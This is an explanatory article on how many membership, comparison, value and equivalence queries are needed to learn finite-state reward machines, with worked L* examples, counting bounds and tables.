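# How many comparisons it takes to learn a finite-state reward function

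## Reward automata and the questions a learner can ask

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a sequence of events one at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and emits rewards that depend on both its state and the latest event. Researchers use these machines in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, for tasks that have stages, a required order or prohibitions. A programmer can write the machine by hand, or a learning algorithm (the learner) can reconstruct it by questioning a person or program that knows the task (the teacher). The number of questions needed depends on the machine's size and the kind of question the teacher can answer.

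### Rewards that depend on history

The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, computes each reward from the environment's current state, the agent's action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks do not fit this model. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with an office gridworld, where an agent moves between squares in four directions. Some squares hold coffee, one holds mail, one is the office, and several hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The same step onto the office square earns 1 if the agent has already fetched coffee and 0 if it has not. A reward that depends on earlier events in this way is called non-Markovian.

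Their reward machine for the task has four states. It starts in u0 and moves to u1 when the agent reaches the coffee. From u1, reaching the office leads to u3 and gives a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration, with or without coffee, leads to u2, after which the reward is always 0. Every other move also gives a reward of 0. An agent that knows both its square and the machine's state has enough information to predict the reward, so standard learning algorithms work again.

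Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, note that one state is enough for any Markovian reward, but that no reward machine can base rewards on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square. Ordinary reward machines also cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that they can output only fixed numbers, such as the rewards of 1 for delivering gold and 1.1 for delivering platinum in its mining task. The bounds for learning ordinary reward machines likewise assume that the same sequence always earns the same reward.

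### From reward machines to Moore machines

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including an initial state; a finite set of input symbols; a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol; and an output rule. A Mealy machine assigns an output to each transition between states, while a Moore machine assigns one to each state. Reward machines are Mealy machines. To learn them, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri first learn a Moore machine and then convert it (*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, 2023).

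Converting a reward machine to a Moore machine requires one copy of each state for every distinct reward on the arrows that enter it. In the coffee task, all arrows into u0, u1 and u2 have reward 0, so those states don't split. The arrow from u1 enters u3 with reward 1, while u3's own loop has reward 0, so u3 splits into "just delivered", with output 1, and "delivered earlier", with output 0. This makes five states. However, "delivered earlier" and "decoration broken" both output 0 forever, so no continuation can tell them apart, and merging them leaves four states.

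The same merging also shrinks the original reward machine, because u2 and u3 behave identically once entered. So the smallest reward machine for this task has three states and the smallest Moore machine has four. Converting a reward machine to a Moore machine multiplies the number of states by at most the number of distinct rewards. A formula may use either count, so a state count from a published diagram needs checking before it is plugged in. Below, n is the number of states of the smallest Moore machine.

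*RM-VLM* (2026), a method for deriving reward machines from task descriptions in natural language, defines each input symbol as the set of propositions that are true at that step. The office gridworld has eight propositions and hence 2⁸ = 256 possible symbols. If no square carries two marks, only nine occur: the eight single events and "nothing happened".

### A three-state example

A much smaller machine is enough to illustrate the queries. It has two input symbols, a and b. A sequence earns 1 if it consists of zero or more a's followed by a single b, and 0 otherwise. The example comes from the project page for *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2025), which names the machine's three states after short sequences that lead to them.

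The initial state q_ε, where ε is the empty sequence, has output 0. The symbol a leads back to q_ε, and b leads to q_b. State q_b has output 1, and either symbol leads to q_ba. State q_ba has output 0, and both symbols loop back to it, so once a sequence reaches q_ba, every later output is 0.

| Sequence | States visited | Final outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | q_ε, q_ε, q_ε, q_ε | 0 | 0 |
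| aab | q_ε, q_ε, q_ε, q_b | 1 | 1 |
| aba | q_ε, q_ε, q_b, q_ba | 0 | 1 |
| bb | q_ε, q_b, q_ba | 0 | 1 |

A sequence's final outcome is the output of the state in which it ends, and its total reward is the sum of the outputs after each symbol. In the rule above, the 1 or 0 that a sequence "earns" is its final outcome. This outcome can depend on earlier symbols, since aab and bb both end in b but only aab earns a 1.

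Two states would not be enough for a Moore machine. Both q_ε and q_ba have output 0, but appending b to a sequence that ends in q_ε produces a 1, and appending it to one that ends in q_ba does not. (With rewards on the arrows, two states do suffice: one that pays 1 for b and 0 for a, and one that pays nothing.)

### Four kinds of query

In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher one sequence and asks whether it is acceptable. The teacher might accept aab and reject aba, for example. To answer, the teacher needs a standard of acceptability that can be applied to a single sequence. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, thought it reasonable to ask a human expert for such labels, but saw that the cases could be hard to produce. A learner that wants a verdict on an X-ray with particular features must first fabricate a convincing X-ray. Similarly, a learner in a gridworld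 may want a label for "coffee, then office on the very next step", which can't happen if the two squares are at opposite ends of the building.

In a value query, the learner shows the teacher one sequence and asks for its reward. For aab, the answer is 1. Since the example has only two reward levels, this answer carries the same information as a yes or no. In the mining task it carries more, because a teacher who answers "acceptable" to both gold and platinum has not separated 1 from 1.1. To answer value queries, the teacher must know the whole reward scale and use it consistently.

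Researchers use the names of these queries loosely. Hsiung and colleagues describe the classical membership query as one that returns the sequence's output value, which makes it a value query whenever there are more than two levels. Researchers who study Mealy machines use output queries, which return one output per symbol. A single output query on aba would return 0, 1, 0, the same information as three value queries on a, ab and aba.

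A comparison query shows two sequences and asks which is better. The answer can depend on whether the teacher compares final outcomes or total rewards, so the teacher and the learner must agree on which to use. For example, aab is better than aba by final outcome, but they tie by total reward. The sequences aaa and bb tie by final outcome, but bb is better by total reward. Once the teacher and the learner agree, the teacher needs only an ordering. Hsiung and colleagues require a total preorder, meaning that any two sequences are comparable, ties are possible, and the answers are transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, also allow the teacher to call two sequences incomparable.

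People may well find this easier than naming a number, since they do not have to keep a numerical scale consistent from one judgment to the next. Shah, Parekh and colleagues gave online workers seven judgment tasks in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). In every task, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from the workers' numerical scores. Comparing was also faster in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), where people judging computer-generated gestures finished a page about six seconds sooner with pairs than with ratings. Neither experiment involved long sequences of events, and having to hold two of those in mind may reduce the advantage.

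In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence to which the automaton assigns the wrong reward. Suppose the learner proposes a two-state machine that outputs 1 whenever the latest symbol is b. This machine is right about aaa, aab and aba but wrong about bb, so the teacher can reject it and return bb. With strong feedback, the teacher also gives the true reward of bb, which is 0. That adds no information here, because the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. With three or more reward levels, the true reward rules out alternatives that the counterexample alone leaves open.

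To accept a proposal, the teacher has to know that it is right about infinitely many sequences. A program that already contains the true automaton can check this by comparing the two machines directly, as Hsiung and colleagues do to implement exact equivalence queries in their experiments. A person who had the automaton in that form would have little reason to teach it by answering questions. Angluin doubted in 1988 that a domain expert could be expected to answer equivalence queries correctly, and some experimental evidence supports her. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a formal specification would always lead to a win in a gridworld game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time and erred toward approval. The specifications were temporal-logic rules, which may be harder or easier to check than a diagram of states. But a bias toward approval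 would be especially harmful in automata learning, because the learner stops as soon as the teacher says yes.

### What a query count has to specify

Query complexity is the number of queries of each kind that a learner needs in the worst case, which means the hardest automaton of a given size and the least helpful counterexamples. Counterexamples can be unhelpful because the teacher may return any sequence on which the two machines disagree. Five quantities appear in the bounds.

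| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | states of the smallest Moore machine | 3 |
| k | input symbols | 2 |
| V | distinct reward levels | 2 |
| m | length of the longest counterexample | 2 if the teacher returns only bb |
| N | distinct sequences the learner asks about | depends on the learner |

The teacher controls m because it chooses the counterexamples. Against the two-state proposal above, it could return bb, or it could return a b followed by ninety-eight a's and another b, which makes m equal to 100. Length matters because learners commonly store every prefix of a counterexample in an observation table, a grid of answers with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. The learner treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state. N is the number of distinct sequences in the table. This is also the number of queries when the teacher gives labels or values, but not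 when it gives comparisons, because each comparison judges a pair of sequences.

Adding all queries into one total would be misleading, because a learner could use no labels, values or comparisons and instead propose every possible automaton in order of size until the teacher accepts one. Labels alone, however, cannot identify the automaton with certainty, no matter how many the learner collects, unless it has some bound on n. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that for any finite set of tests, there is a wrong machine that passes all of them.

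When no teacher can answer equivalence queries, a learner usually runs a list of test sequences instead, and the length of that list roughly indicates how many tests a single equivalence query replaces. The W-method, a standard way to build the list, takes a sequence that reaches each state of the proposed machine, appends every string of symbols up to some length, and then appends suffixes that distinguish the states. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), the basic form of the method guarantees that a system is equivalent to the proposed machine if it passes every test and has no more states than that machine.

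For the correct three-state machine above, the sequences ε, b and ba reach the states, and the suffixes ε and b tell them apart. The construction gives 11 distinct sequences, and labels for these exclude every wrong machine with up to three states. Excluding every wrong machine with up to four states takes 23 labels, and with up to five states it takes 47. The list roughly doubles with each extra state because there are two input symbols; with k symbols it grows by a factor of about k. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes a toy coffee machine with four inputs that needs 112 tests for one check that allows for two extra states.

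The other substitute is random sampling, which replaces certainty with PAC identification. With high probability, the learner finds an automaton that errs on at most a chosen small fraction of sequences. For a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the learner needs 369 sampled sequences at the first check, by the formula of Hsiung and colleagues, and about 70 more at each check than at the previous one. If the teacher is a person, they have to read and judge every sequence.

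Counting membership queries and comparisons separately also allows them to be weighted differently. In their 2023 work on robot task specifications, Shah and colleagues measure the burden of a session as a times the number of membership queries plus b times the number of comparisons, with a and b chosen to suit the teacher. If a is infinite and b is 1, the learner uses a comparison instead of a membership query wherever it has the choice.

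## What comparisons can recover, and the fewest answers that could suffice

The number of answers a learner needs depends on what it must learn. Hsiung and colleagues distinguish two strict targets: exact equivalence, where the learned automaton gives every sequence its true reward, and order-respecting equivalence, where it only has to rank every pair of sequences correctly, ties included. PAC identification is looser than exact equivalence because it tolerates rare errors.

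For some purposes the ordering is enough. An agent that can choose freely between gold and platinum will take the platinum whether its reward is 1.1 or 3. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the rewards matter too. In the mining task, gold has a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1. Suppose one route always leads to gold, and another leads to platinum half the time and to nothing otherwise. The second route is worth 0.55 on average, so the agent should take the first. If platinum had a reward of 3, the second route would be worth 1.5 and the agent should take it. A teacher who compares final outcomes gives the same answers in both cases.

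### What comparisons of final outcomes leave open

In the three-state example, the outputs are 0 and 1. If they were 3 and 7 instead, aab would still be better than aaa, and aaa would still tie with bb. The same is true of any automaton: if new reward levels replace the old ones in the same order, every comparison of final outcomes comes out as before. So comparisons fix the levels only up to an order-preserving relabelling, however many the learner makes. (Comparisons of total reward leave different changes undetected.)

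Comparisons do determine the rest of the machine: its states, its transitions and the ranking of its levels. Two prefixes lead to different states of the smallest Moore machine exactly when some suffix gives them different final outcomes, and a comparison that allows ties can detect this difference.

Sometimes the ranking is enough to work out the numbers. If the learner knows that the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, and it finds one sequence that is better than another, then the better one earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. The only two machines with these levels that comparisons can't tell apart are the one that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1. But if the possible rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the true machine uses two of them, there are six possible pairs of levels, and all six give identical comparisons. One value query for each level in use would identify the rewards.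 Hsiung and colleagues use strong feedback instead, so each counterexample reveals the level of at most one more group of tied sequences.

Shah and colleagues study a weaker kind of comparison, in which the teacher's ranking can be finer than the division into acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a teacher might prefer shorter paths through a maze and accept every path below some length. The only requirement is that the teacher never ranks an unacceptable sequence at or above an acceptable one. Every ranking satisfies this requirement if all sequences are acceptable or if none are. Comparisons alone can therefore never rule out the automaton that accepts everything or the one that accepts nothing, and the learner needs labels to find the cutoff. It may need only a few, since Shah and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the whole ranking could find the cutoff by binary search.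 With five ranks there are six possible cutoffs, so three labels would be enough.

### Why the teacher must be able to declare a tie

A machine with V reward levels always produces ties, since among any V + 1 sequences at least two have the same final outcome. If the teacher has to name a winner anyway, the learner cannot recognize these ties.

In the three-state example, aaa and bb both earn 0, so a teacher who must choose between them might pick aaa. The learner then asks the teacher to compare aab with aaa, and the teacher correctly picks aab. These answers fit the true machine, in which only aab earns 1, but they also fit a machine in which aab and aaa both earn 1 and bb earns 0.

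No finite set of forced choices can establish that two sequences have equal rewards. If the teacher's answers are consistent, the learner can rank all the sequences it has asked about from best to worst. It can then split the ranking between any two of them, assigning 1 to every sequence above the split and 0 to every sequence below, without contradicting any answer. Some automaton always produces those rewards, such as one with a separate state for every prefix of the ranked sequences.

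A known limit on the number of states may solve this problem by excluding the large automata that the argument relies on. A teacher may also prefer aaa to bb on one occasion and bb to aaa on another, which reveals a tie if the learner can assume that neither answer was a mistake. Without either of these, the learner can never establish that two rows of its observation table are equal. Hsiung and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing ties.

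### Counting the candidates

A counting argument gives a minimum number of answers. If every question has r possible answers, then q questions can produce at most r^q different sequences of answers. Each sequence leads the learner to one final automaton, so the learner can reach any of M candidates only if r^q is at least M. This holds even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

The same argument can be put in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of M candidates takes log₂ M bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, a comparison with ties at most log₂ 3 (about 1.585), and a value at most log₂ V.

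To estimate M, start with the transitions. Each of the n states has k outgoing arrows, and each arrow can end in any of the n states, which gives n^(kn) possibilities. The outputs can be assigned in V^n ways. The names of the states other than the initial one make no difference, so the total has to be divided by the (n − 1)! ways of naming them:

M ≈ n^(kn) · V^n / (n − 1)!

*On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*, by Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit, gives this formula as an upper limit for V = 2. The limit is too high because it counts machines with states that no sequence reaches and machines with states that behave identically.

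With three states, two symbols and two reward levels, the formula gives 3⁶ · 2³ / 2 = 2,916 machines, or 11.5 bits, which would require at least 12 labels or 8 comparisons. Domaratzki and colleagues used a computer to count the minimal automata with exactly three states and found 1,028. Sequence *A129622* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the same number. Ten labels can separate at most 1,024 automata, so at least 11 labels, or 7 comparisons, are needed. Including the 26 automata with one or two states brings the total to 1,054 but doesn't change either minimum.

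*Counting distinct n-state DFAs* (2024) extends the totals to seven states. The table gives the resulting minimums for two symbols and two reward levels.

| States, at most | Automata | Bits | Bits by the formula | Fewest labels | Fewest comparisons with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,054 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 57,068 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 3,762,374 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 22 | 14 |
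| 6 | 290,480,170 | 28.1 | 30.1 | 29 | 18 |
| 7 | 25,784,367,022 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 35 | 22 |

The formula is about 1.5 to 2.2 bits too high in these cases. That is close enough for an estimate, but using it to prove that a proposed number of questions is too small could give an answer that is off by a question or two. Domaratzki and colleagues also provide a safe lower limit. They start with a minimal automaton that uses one symbol and add the arrows for the other k − 1 symbols in every possible way. The resulting automata are all minimal, and no two are equivalent. For three states and two symbols, this gives 12 · 27 = 324 automata, so at least 9 labels are needed.

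The main term in the formula for the minimum is (k − 1)n log₂ n, because the arrows contribute kn log₂ n bits and ignoring the names of the states removes roughly n log₂ n. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) uses the same growth rate, but as an upper limit on how many whole automata its learner might have to propose.

Each extra symbol adds n arrows and therefore about n log₂ n bits, which is 4.8 bits for three states. *Counting distinct n-state DFAs* gives 1,054 automata with at most three states for two symbols, 42,042 for three symbols, 1,353,214 for four and 39,676,458 for five. The successive increases are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.9 bits, close to the estimate.

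Increasing the number of reward levels V raises the n log₂ V term, but it also makes each value more informative. With three states, two symbols and eight levels, the formula gives 17.5 bits. Each value now provides up to 3 bits, so six values could be enough, compared with 12 when there are only two levels. Comparisons do not become more informative, because they still have only three possible answers.

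### How much an answer usually tells the learner

A comparison provides the full 1.585 bits only if all three answers are equally likely. If two sequences each independently have a 50% chance of earning 1 and a 50% chance of earning 0, they tie half the time, and each is better a quarter of the time. The answer then provides 1.5 bits on average. Labels for both sequences would provide 2 bits, because they would also show whether tied sequences both earn 1 or both earn 0.

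The table repeats the calculation for sequences that earn rewards less often. In the last column, the teacher has to name a winner and flips a coin to break ties. All the figures assume the two outcomes are independent.

| Chance that a sequence earns 1 | One label | Two labels | One comparison with ties | One comparison without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
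| 1% | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.020 |

When rewards are rare, a comparison that allows ties gives nearly as much information as two labels. A tie then almost certainly means that both sequences earn 0, so the learner loses little by not seeing the labels separately. But every kind of answer gives much less information than when rewards are common. Forbidding ties greatly reduces the information in every row, and at a 50% chance of reward it removes two thirds.

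The weaker comparisons that Shah and colleagues use provide less information. If the teacher says that x is better than y, the learner can rule out only the case in which y is acceptable and x is not. If the four combinations of labels were equally likely beforehand, three remain, and the answer provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. At that rate, the 10 bits for a three-state machine would take about 24 answers, and the learner would still need a label to rule out the automaton that accepts everything. An answer of "equally good" provides 1 bit under the same assumption, because it means that the labels match. "Incomparable" provides no information. These numbers fit the view, which Shah and colleagues take from earlier work, that people compare sequences more accurately than they label them but that each comparison is less informative. In an actual session, the number of comparisons that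 provide as much information as one label also depends on which questions the learner picks.

A learner can get more than 1.5 bits from a comparison by choosing sequences whose outcomes are not independent. There are 26 two-level automata with at most two states over the symbols a and b. Suppose the learner treats them as equally likely and first compares the empty sequence with a. The empty sequence is better in 8 automata, a is better in 8, and the two tie in 10, so the comparison provides 1.58 bits, almost the maximum. If a is better, comparing b with aa splits the remaining automata into groups of 2, 2 and 4, which provides 1.5 bits. The first label always provides exactly 1 bit, because every automaton has a counterpart with 0 and 1 swapped.

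A third possible answer does not always reduce the number of questions a learner needs. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, analyzes a game in which the learner guesses a secret number and the teacher replies "correct", "too high" or "too low". Because "correct" ends the game, the replies that continue it distinguish only two cases, so the minimum is based on log₂ rather than the log₃ that counting three answers would suggest. Wissmann proves that if the number lies in a known range of m values, the teacher can force any learner to use more than ⌊log₂ m⌋ guesses.

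### When almost every sequence earns nothing

For some automata, the counting minimum is far too low to be useful. Suppose a task rewards only one sequence, which is n − 2 symbols long, like a code that opens a lock. The automaton needs n − 1 states to track how much of the code has been entered correctly, and one more for sequences that contain a mistake or continue past the end, for a total of n states.

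There are k^(n−2) possible codes. When the learner tries one and the teacher says no, only that code is eliminated. Labels for shorter or longer sequences eliminate nothing. In the worst case, the teacher says no until one code is left, so the learner needs k^(n−2) − 1 labels. Angluin gave this argument in 1988 for binary sequences.

A comparison can test two codes at once, and a tie rules out both. Learning from comparisons therefore takes at least half as many queries as learning from labels. The same bound holds in the worst case whenever there are two reward levels, because a learner that has only labels can replace any comparison of final outcomes with two label queries, one for each sequence. If the teacher cannot declare a tie, comparisons may have no advantage over labels for codes, because each forced choice rules out only the losing sequence.

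With six states and eight symbols, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 codes, and the learner may need 4,095 labels or 2,048 comparisons with ties. The counting formula gives 123 bits for all machines of this size, which corresponds to 124 labels or 78 comparisons. The safe lower limit of Domaratzki and colleagues gives 117 labels or 74 comparisons. The gap is even larger if the learner knows from the start that the task is a code of length four, because picking one of 4,096 codes takes only 12 bits. The worst case is still 4,095 labels, since each "no" is so predictable that it provides almost no information.

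Adding a seventh state raises the formula's minimum from 124 labels to 155, but raises the number of labels for codes to 32,767. With only two symbols, a seven-state code takes up to 31 labels, fewer than the 35 in the table above. An eight-state code takes up to 63, more than the formula's 44.

Trying codes in random order does not help much, because the learner would still need about 2,048 labels on average for the six-state code. Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues (1994) showed in *The query complexity of learning DFA* that a known lower limit on membership queries also applies to randomized learners.

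Few real tasks are as strict as a code. A task might also require four of the eight events in a certain order, but ignore anything that happens in between and output 1 from the time all four have occurred. There are still 4,096 possible orders, but a random sequence of 60 events contains the right four in the right order about 95% of the time. Once the learner has one acceptable sequence, it can remove the events one by one, putting back any that the sequence needs to stay acceptable. After 60 more labels, only the four required events are left. So how hard a task is to learn from labels depends on how easily the learner can find a sequence that earns a reward, as well as on the number of states and symbols.

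Accepting an approximately correct machine avoids the problem, but the result may not be useful. Angluin notes that the number of random samples needed for PAC identification of a secret code grows only linearly with the code's length. If the code turns up among the samples, the learner has it. If it does not, it is probably so rare that getting it wrong hardly affects the error rate. For the six-state code, a machine that never gives any reward is wrong about one in 4,096 sequences of length four (0.02%), well within a 1% error limit when the samples are random sequences of that length. But an agent trained on that machine would have no reason to enter the code. Using PAC identification for such a task therefore requires a sampling distribution that includes successful sequences reasonably often.

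### Why one kind of query is not enough

Researchers usually call a learning method efficient if the number of queries it needs is at most polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as n, k and m. The code example shows that no method can be efficient with labels alone, even if the learner knows n. The same is true of comparisons alone, since they save at most half the queries.

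A single equivalence query solves the code example. The learner proposes a machine that never gives a reward, and the only possible counterexample is the code. But Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that equivalence queries alone are not enough for finite automata in general. The proof uses binary sequences of r blocks, each with two halves of length r. For each block, the true automaton checks whether the two halves agree at one position, and it accepts the sequence if all the checks succeed. The learner has to find out which positions the automaton checks.

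The teacher answers each proposal as unhelpfully as possible. If the proposed automaton rejects some sequence in which the two halves of every block are identical, the teacher returns that sequence. All the candidates accept it, so the learner eliminates none. If the proposed automaton accepts all such sequences, it must also accept some sequence in which the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions, because an automaton of polynomial size has too few states to store the whole first half of a block and compare it with the second when r is large. The teacher returns this sequence and says that it should be rejected. At most a fraction (3/4)^r of the candidates accept it, so the learner eliminates at most that fraction. For r = 50, this is less than one in a million.

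This result depends on the learner having to propose automata of reasonable size. In the 1988 paper, Angluin described how a learner free to propose any set of sequences could propose the set of those that more than half of the remaining candidates accept. Any counterexample would then eliminate at least half of the candidates, and ten proposals would be enough for the 1,054 automata with at most three states and two symbols. But an automaton for this majority vote might have to track all the candidates at once, and the teacher would have to check it.

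The counterexamples are essential because, if the teacher answers a wrong proposal with only "no", proposing a machine for one code eliminates just that code, as a label does. Angluin showed that labels and yes-or-no equivalence queries together can still require exponentially many questions. Wissmann later proved in Agda, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, that no learner can manage with polynomially many queries of these two kinds.

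Angluin showed in 1987, with an algorithm called L*, that efficient learning is possible when labels are combined with equivalence queries that return counterexamples. In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager call this combination a "Goldilocks zone" because neither kind of query is enough on its own.

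## Counting membership and equivalence queries

Angluin's L* stores every label in an observation table and proposes an automaton only when the table describes a complete one.

### The steps of L*

The learner keeps a list of prefixes, S, and a list of suffixes, E. Both start with only the empty sequence ε. The table has a row for each prefix in S and for each extension, meaning a prefix in S with one more symbol at the end. It has a column for each suffix in E. The cell in row s and column e holds the label of s followed by e.

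1. Fill the table. The learner asks a membership query for every sequence whose label it lacks.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that every extension has the same row of labels as some prefix in S. An extension with a new row leads to a state that the learner has not recorded, so the learner adds it to S and returns to step 1.
3. Check that the table is consistent. If two prefixes in S have equal rows, adding the same symbol to both should again give equal rows. If adding the symbol σ gives rows that differ in column e, the learner adds σe as a new column, which separates the two prefixes, and returns to step 1.
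4. Propose an automaton with one state for each distinct row in S. From the state of prefix s, the arrow for σ leads to the state whose row matches that of sσ. The column for ε gives the outputs. If the teacher accepts, the learner stops.
5. Process the counterexample. The learner adds it and all its prefixes to S and returns to step 1.

### The three-state example in full

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate L* on the three-state machine, with a teacher who returns the counterexample bab. The first table contains ε and its extensions a and b, with labels 0, 0 and 1. It is not closed, because no prefix in S has the row 1. The learner adds b to S and asks about ba and bb, which both earn 0. The table is now closed, and it is consistent because ε and b have different rows.

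The first proposal therefore has two states. The initial state outputs 0, and the other outputs 1. From the initial state, the machine stays there on a and moves to the other state on b. From the other state, it returns on either symbol. This machine is correct for every sequence of up to two symbols. But ba returns it to the initial state, so it outputs 1 for bab, when the correct reward is 0.

Since b is already in S, the learner adds only ba and bab, then labels the new extensions. Now ε and ba have equal rows, but appending b gives 1 for ε and 0 for ba. To fix this inconsistency, the learner adds the suffix b as a second column.

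| Step | New sequences | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the first table | ε, a, b | 3 |
| Close it by adding b to S | ba, bb | 5 |
| Add the counterexample and its prefixes | bab, baa, baba, babb | 9 |
| Add the suffix b | ab, bbb, baab, babab, babbb | 14 |

The finished table follows, with the sequence behind each label. The first four rows are the prefixes in S, and the other five are extensions.

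| Row | Suffix ε | Suffix b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε: 0 | b: 1 | q_ε |
| b | b: 1 | bb: 0 | q_b |
| ba | ba: 0 | bab: 0 | q_ba |
| bab | bab: 0 | babb: 0 | q_ba |
| a | a: 0 | ab: 1 | q_ε |
| bb | bb: 0 | bbb: 0 | q_ba |
| baa | baa: 0 | baab: 0 | q_ba |
| baba | baba: 0 | babab: 0 | q_ba |
| babb | babb: 0 | babbb: 0 | q_ba |

The nine rows and two columns make 18 cells. Four sequences (b, bb, bab and babb) appear twice, which leaves 14 distinct sequences. The learner has to ask for the labels of only 13, because it can work out the label of bab from the rejection of its first proposal. That proposal gave bab a 1, and the only other reward is 0. The table is closed and consistent, its three different rows give the three states, and the teacher accepts the second proposal.

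### Why n proposals are enough

Suppose a closed and consistent table has r distinct rows in S, so the proposal has r states. Any machine that agrees with the table needs at least r states, because prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. If such a machine has exactly r states, it has one for each row, and the rows of the extensions determine all its arrows. So the proposal is the only machine with r or fewer states that agrees with the table.

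A counterexample rules out the proposed r-state machine. The next proposal must fit the old labels and the new one, so it has at least r + 1 states. The number of distinct rows never exceeds n, because two prefixes that lead to the same true state get the same label after every suffix. The first proposal has at least one state, so the teacher can reject at most n − 1 proposals before accepting one.

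In the example, this allows three proposals. The learner needed only two because it found the state q_b by closing the table, without a counterexample.

The same reasoning limits the size of the table. S starts with one prefix. Closing the table adds at most n − 1 more, and each of the n − 1 possible counterexamples adds at most m, for a total of n + m(n − 1). Each prefix has k extensions, so the number of rows is at most k + 1 times that. E starts with one suffix and gains at most n − 1, because each new column splits a group of prefixes that had equal rows. The number of membership queries is therefore at most

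(k + 1) · n · (n + m(n − 1)),

which is of order kmn². For the example, with n = 3, k = 2 and m = 3, the formula gives 81. The actual table was much smaller, mostly because the teacher returned one counterexample instead of two and S ended up with four prefixes instead of nine.

### Finding one useful suffix

L* stores every prefix of a counterexample, but a single suffix is enough to reveal a new state. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed how to find such a suffix by binary search. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* contain a proof short enough to follow on the example.

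For each position i in the counterexample, the learner runs the proposed machine on the first i symbols. It then takes the stored prefix for the state the machine reaches, appends the rest of the counterexample, and asks for the label of the resulting string. At position 0 this string is the counterexample itself, so the label is the true one. At the last position nothing remains to append, so the label matches the machine's wrong output, which means the label must change between two adjacent positions along the way.

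| Symbols read from bab | Stored prefix | Rest | Sequence to label | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | bab | bab | 0 |
| 1 | b | ab | bab | 0 |
| 2 | ε | b | b | 1 |
| 3 | b | ε | b | 1 |

The change comes when the machine reads the a. The machine treats ba as equivalent to ε, but adding b to each gives different labels, so ba is a new state and b is the suffix that separates it from ε. The learner already knows all the labels here, but in general binary search needs about log₂ m of them. In *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, Isberner and Steffen (2014) describe the task as finding two neighbouring entries that differ in a list of zeros and ones that starts with 0 and ends with 1. They add that the method is tricky to program correctly and that its correctness has sometimes been disputed.

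The learner now adds only ba to S and b to E. The table has seven rows and two columns, which contain 11 distinct sequences instead of 14. The learner no longer needs baba, babab and babbb.

S and E now have at most n entries each, so the table has at most (k + 1)n² cells. Adding the binary searches gives a bound of (k + 1)n² + n log₂ m, which is of order kn² + n log m. The bound now grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the counterexample's length, m.

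The difference is clearest with an unhelpful teacher. Suppose the teacher rejects the first proposal with a b, ninety-eight a's and another b, instead of bab. L* then stores all 100 prefixes, and its finished table contains 305 distinct sequences. Binary search finds a suffix after seven steps, and the learner needs 19 distinct sequences in total. (The table rounds logarithms up.)

| Length of the counterexample | L*, upper bound | L*, actual | Binary search, upper bound | Binary search, actual |
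|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 14 | 33 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,827 | 305 | 48 | 19 |

But the sequences are long, because the learner has to append the suffix that the search finds, ninety-seven a's and a b, to every row. The 19 sequences contain 1,114 symbols, compared with 25 symbols for the 11 sequences after bab. A person reading them would have to read about 45 times as many symbols, although the number of queries less than doubles.

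A better remedy is to ask for short counterexamples. If a proposed machine with r states differs from a target machine with n states, some sequence of at most n + r − 2 symbols distinguishes them. A wrong proposal has fewer than n states, so m is at most 2n − 3 if the teacher returns the shortest counterexample. For a three-state target, this limit is three symbols, the length of bab.

### What later learners changed

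Discrimination trees, which Kearns and Vazirani introduced in 1994, let the learner identify a prefix's state without filling a whole table row. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a state. To place a new prefix, the learner appends the first suffix, asks for the label of the resulting string, and follows the matching branch. It repeats this with the suffix at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. With eight states, a table may need eight labels per row, while a balanced tree needs three per prefix.

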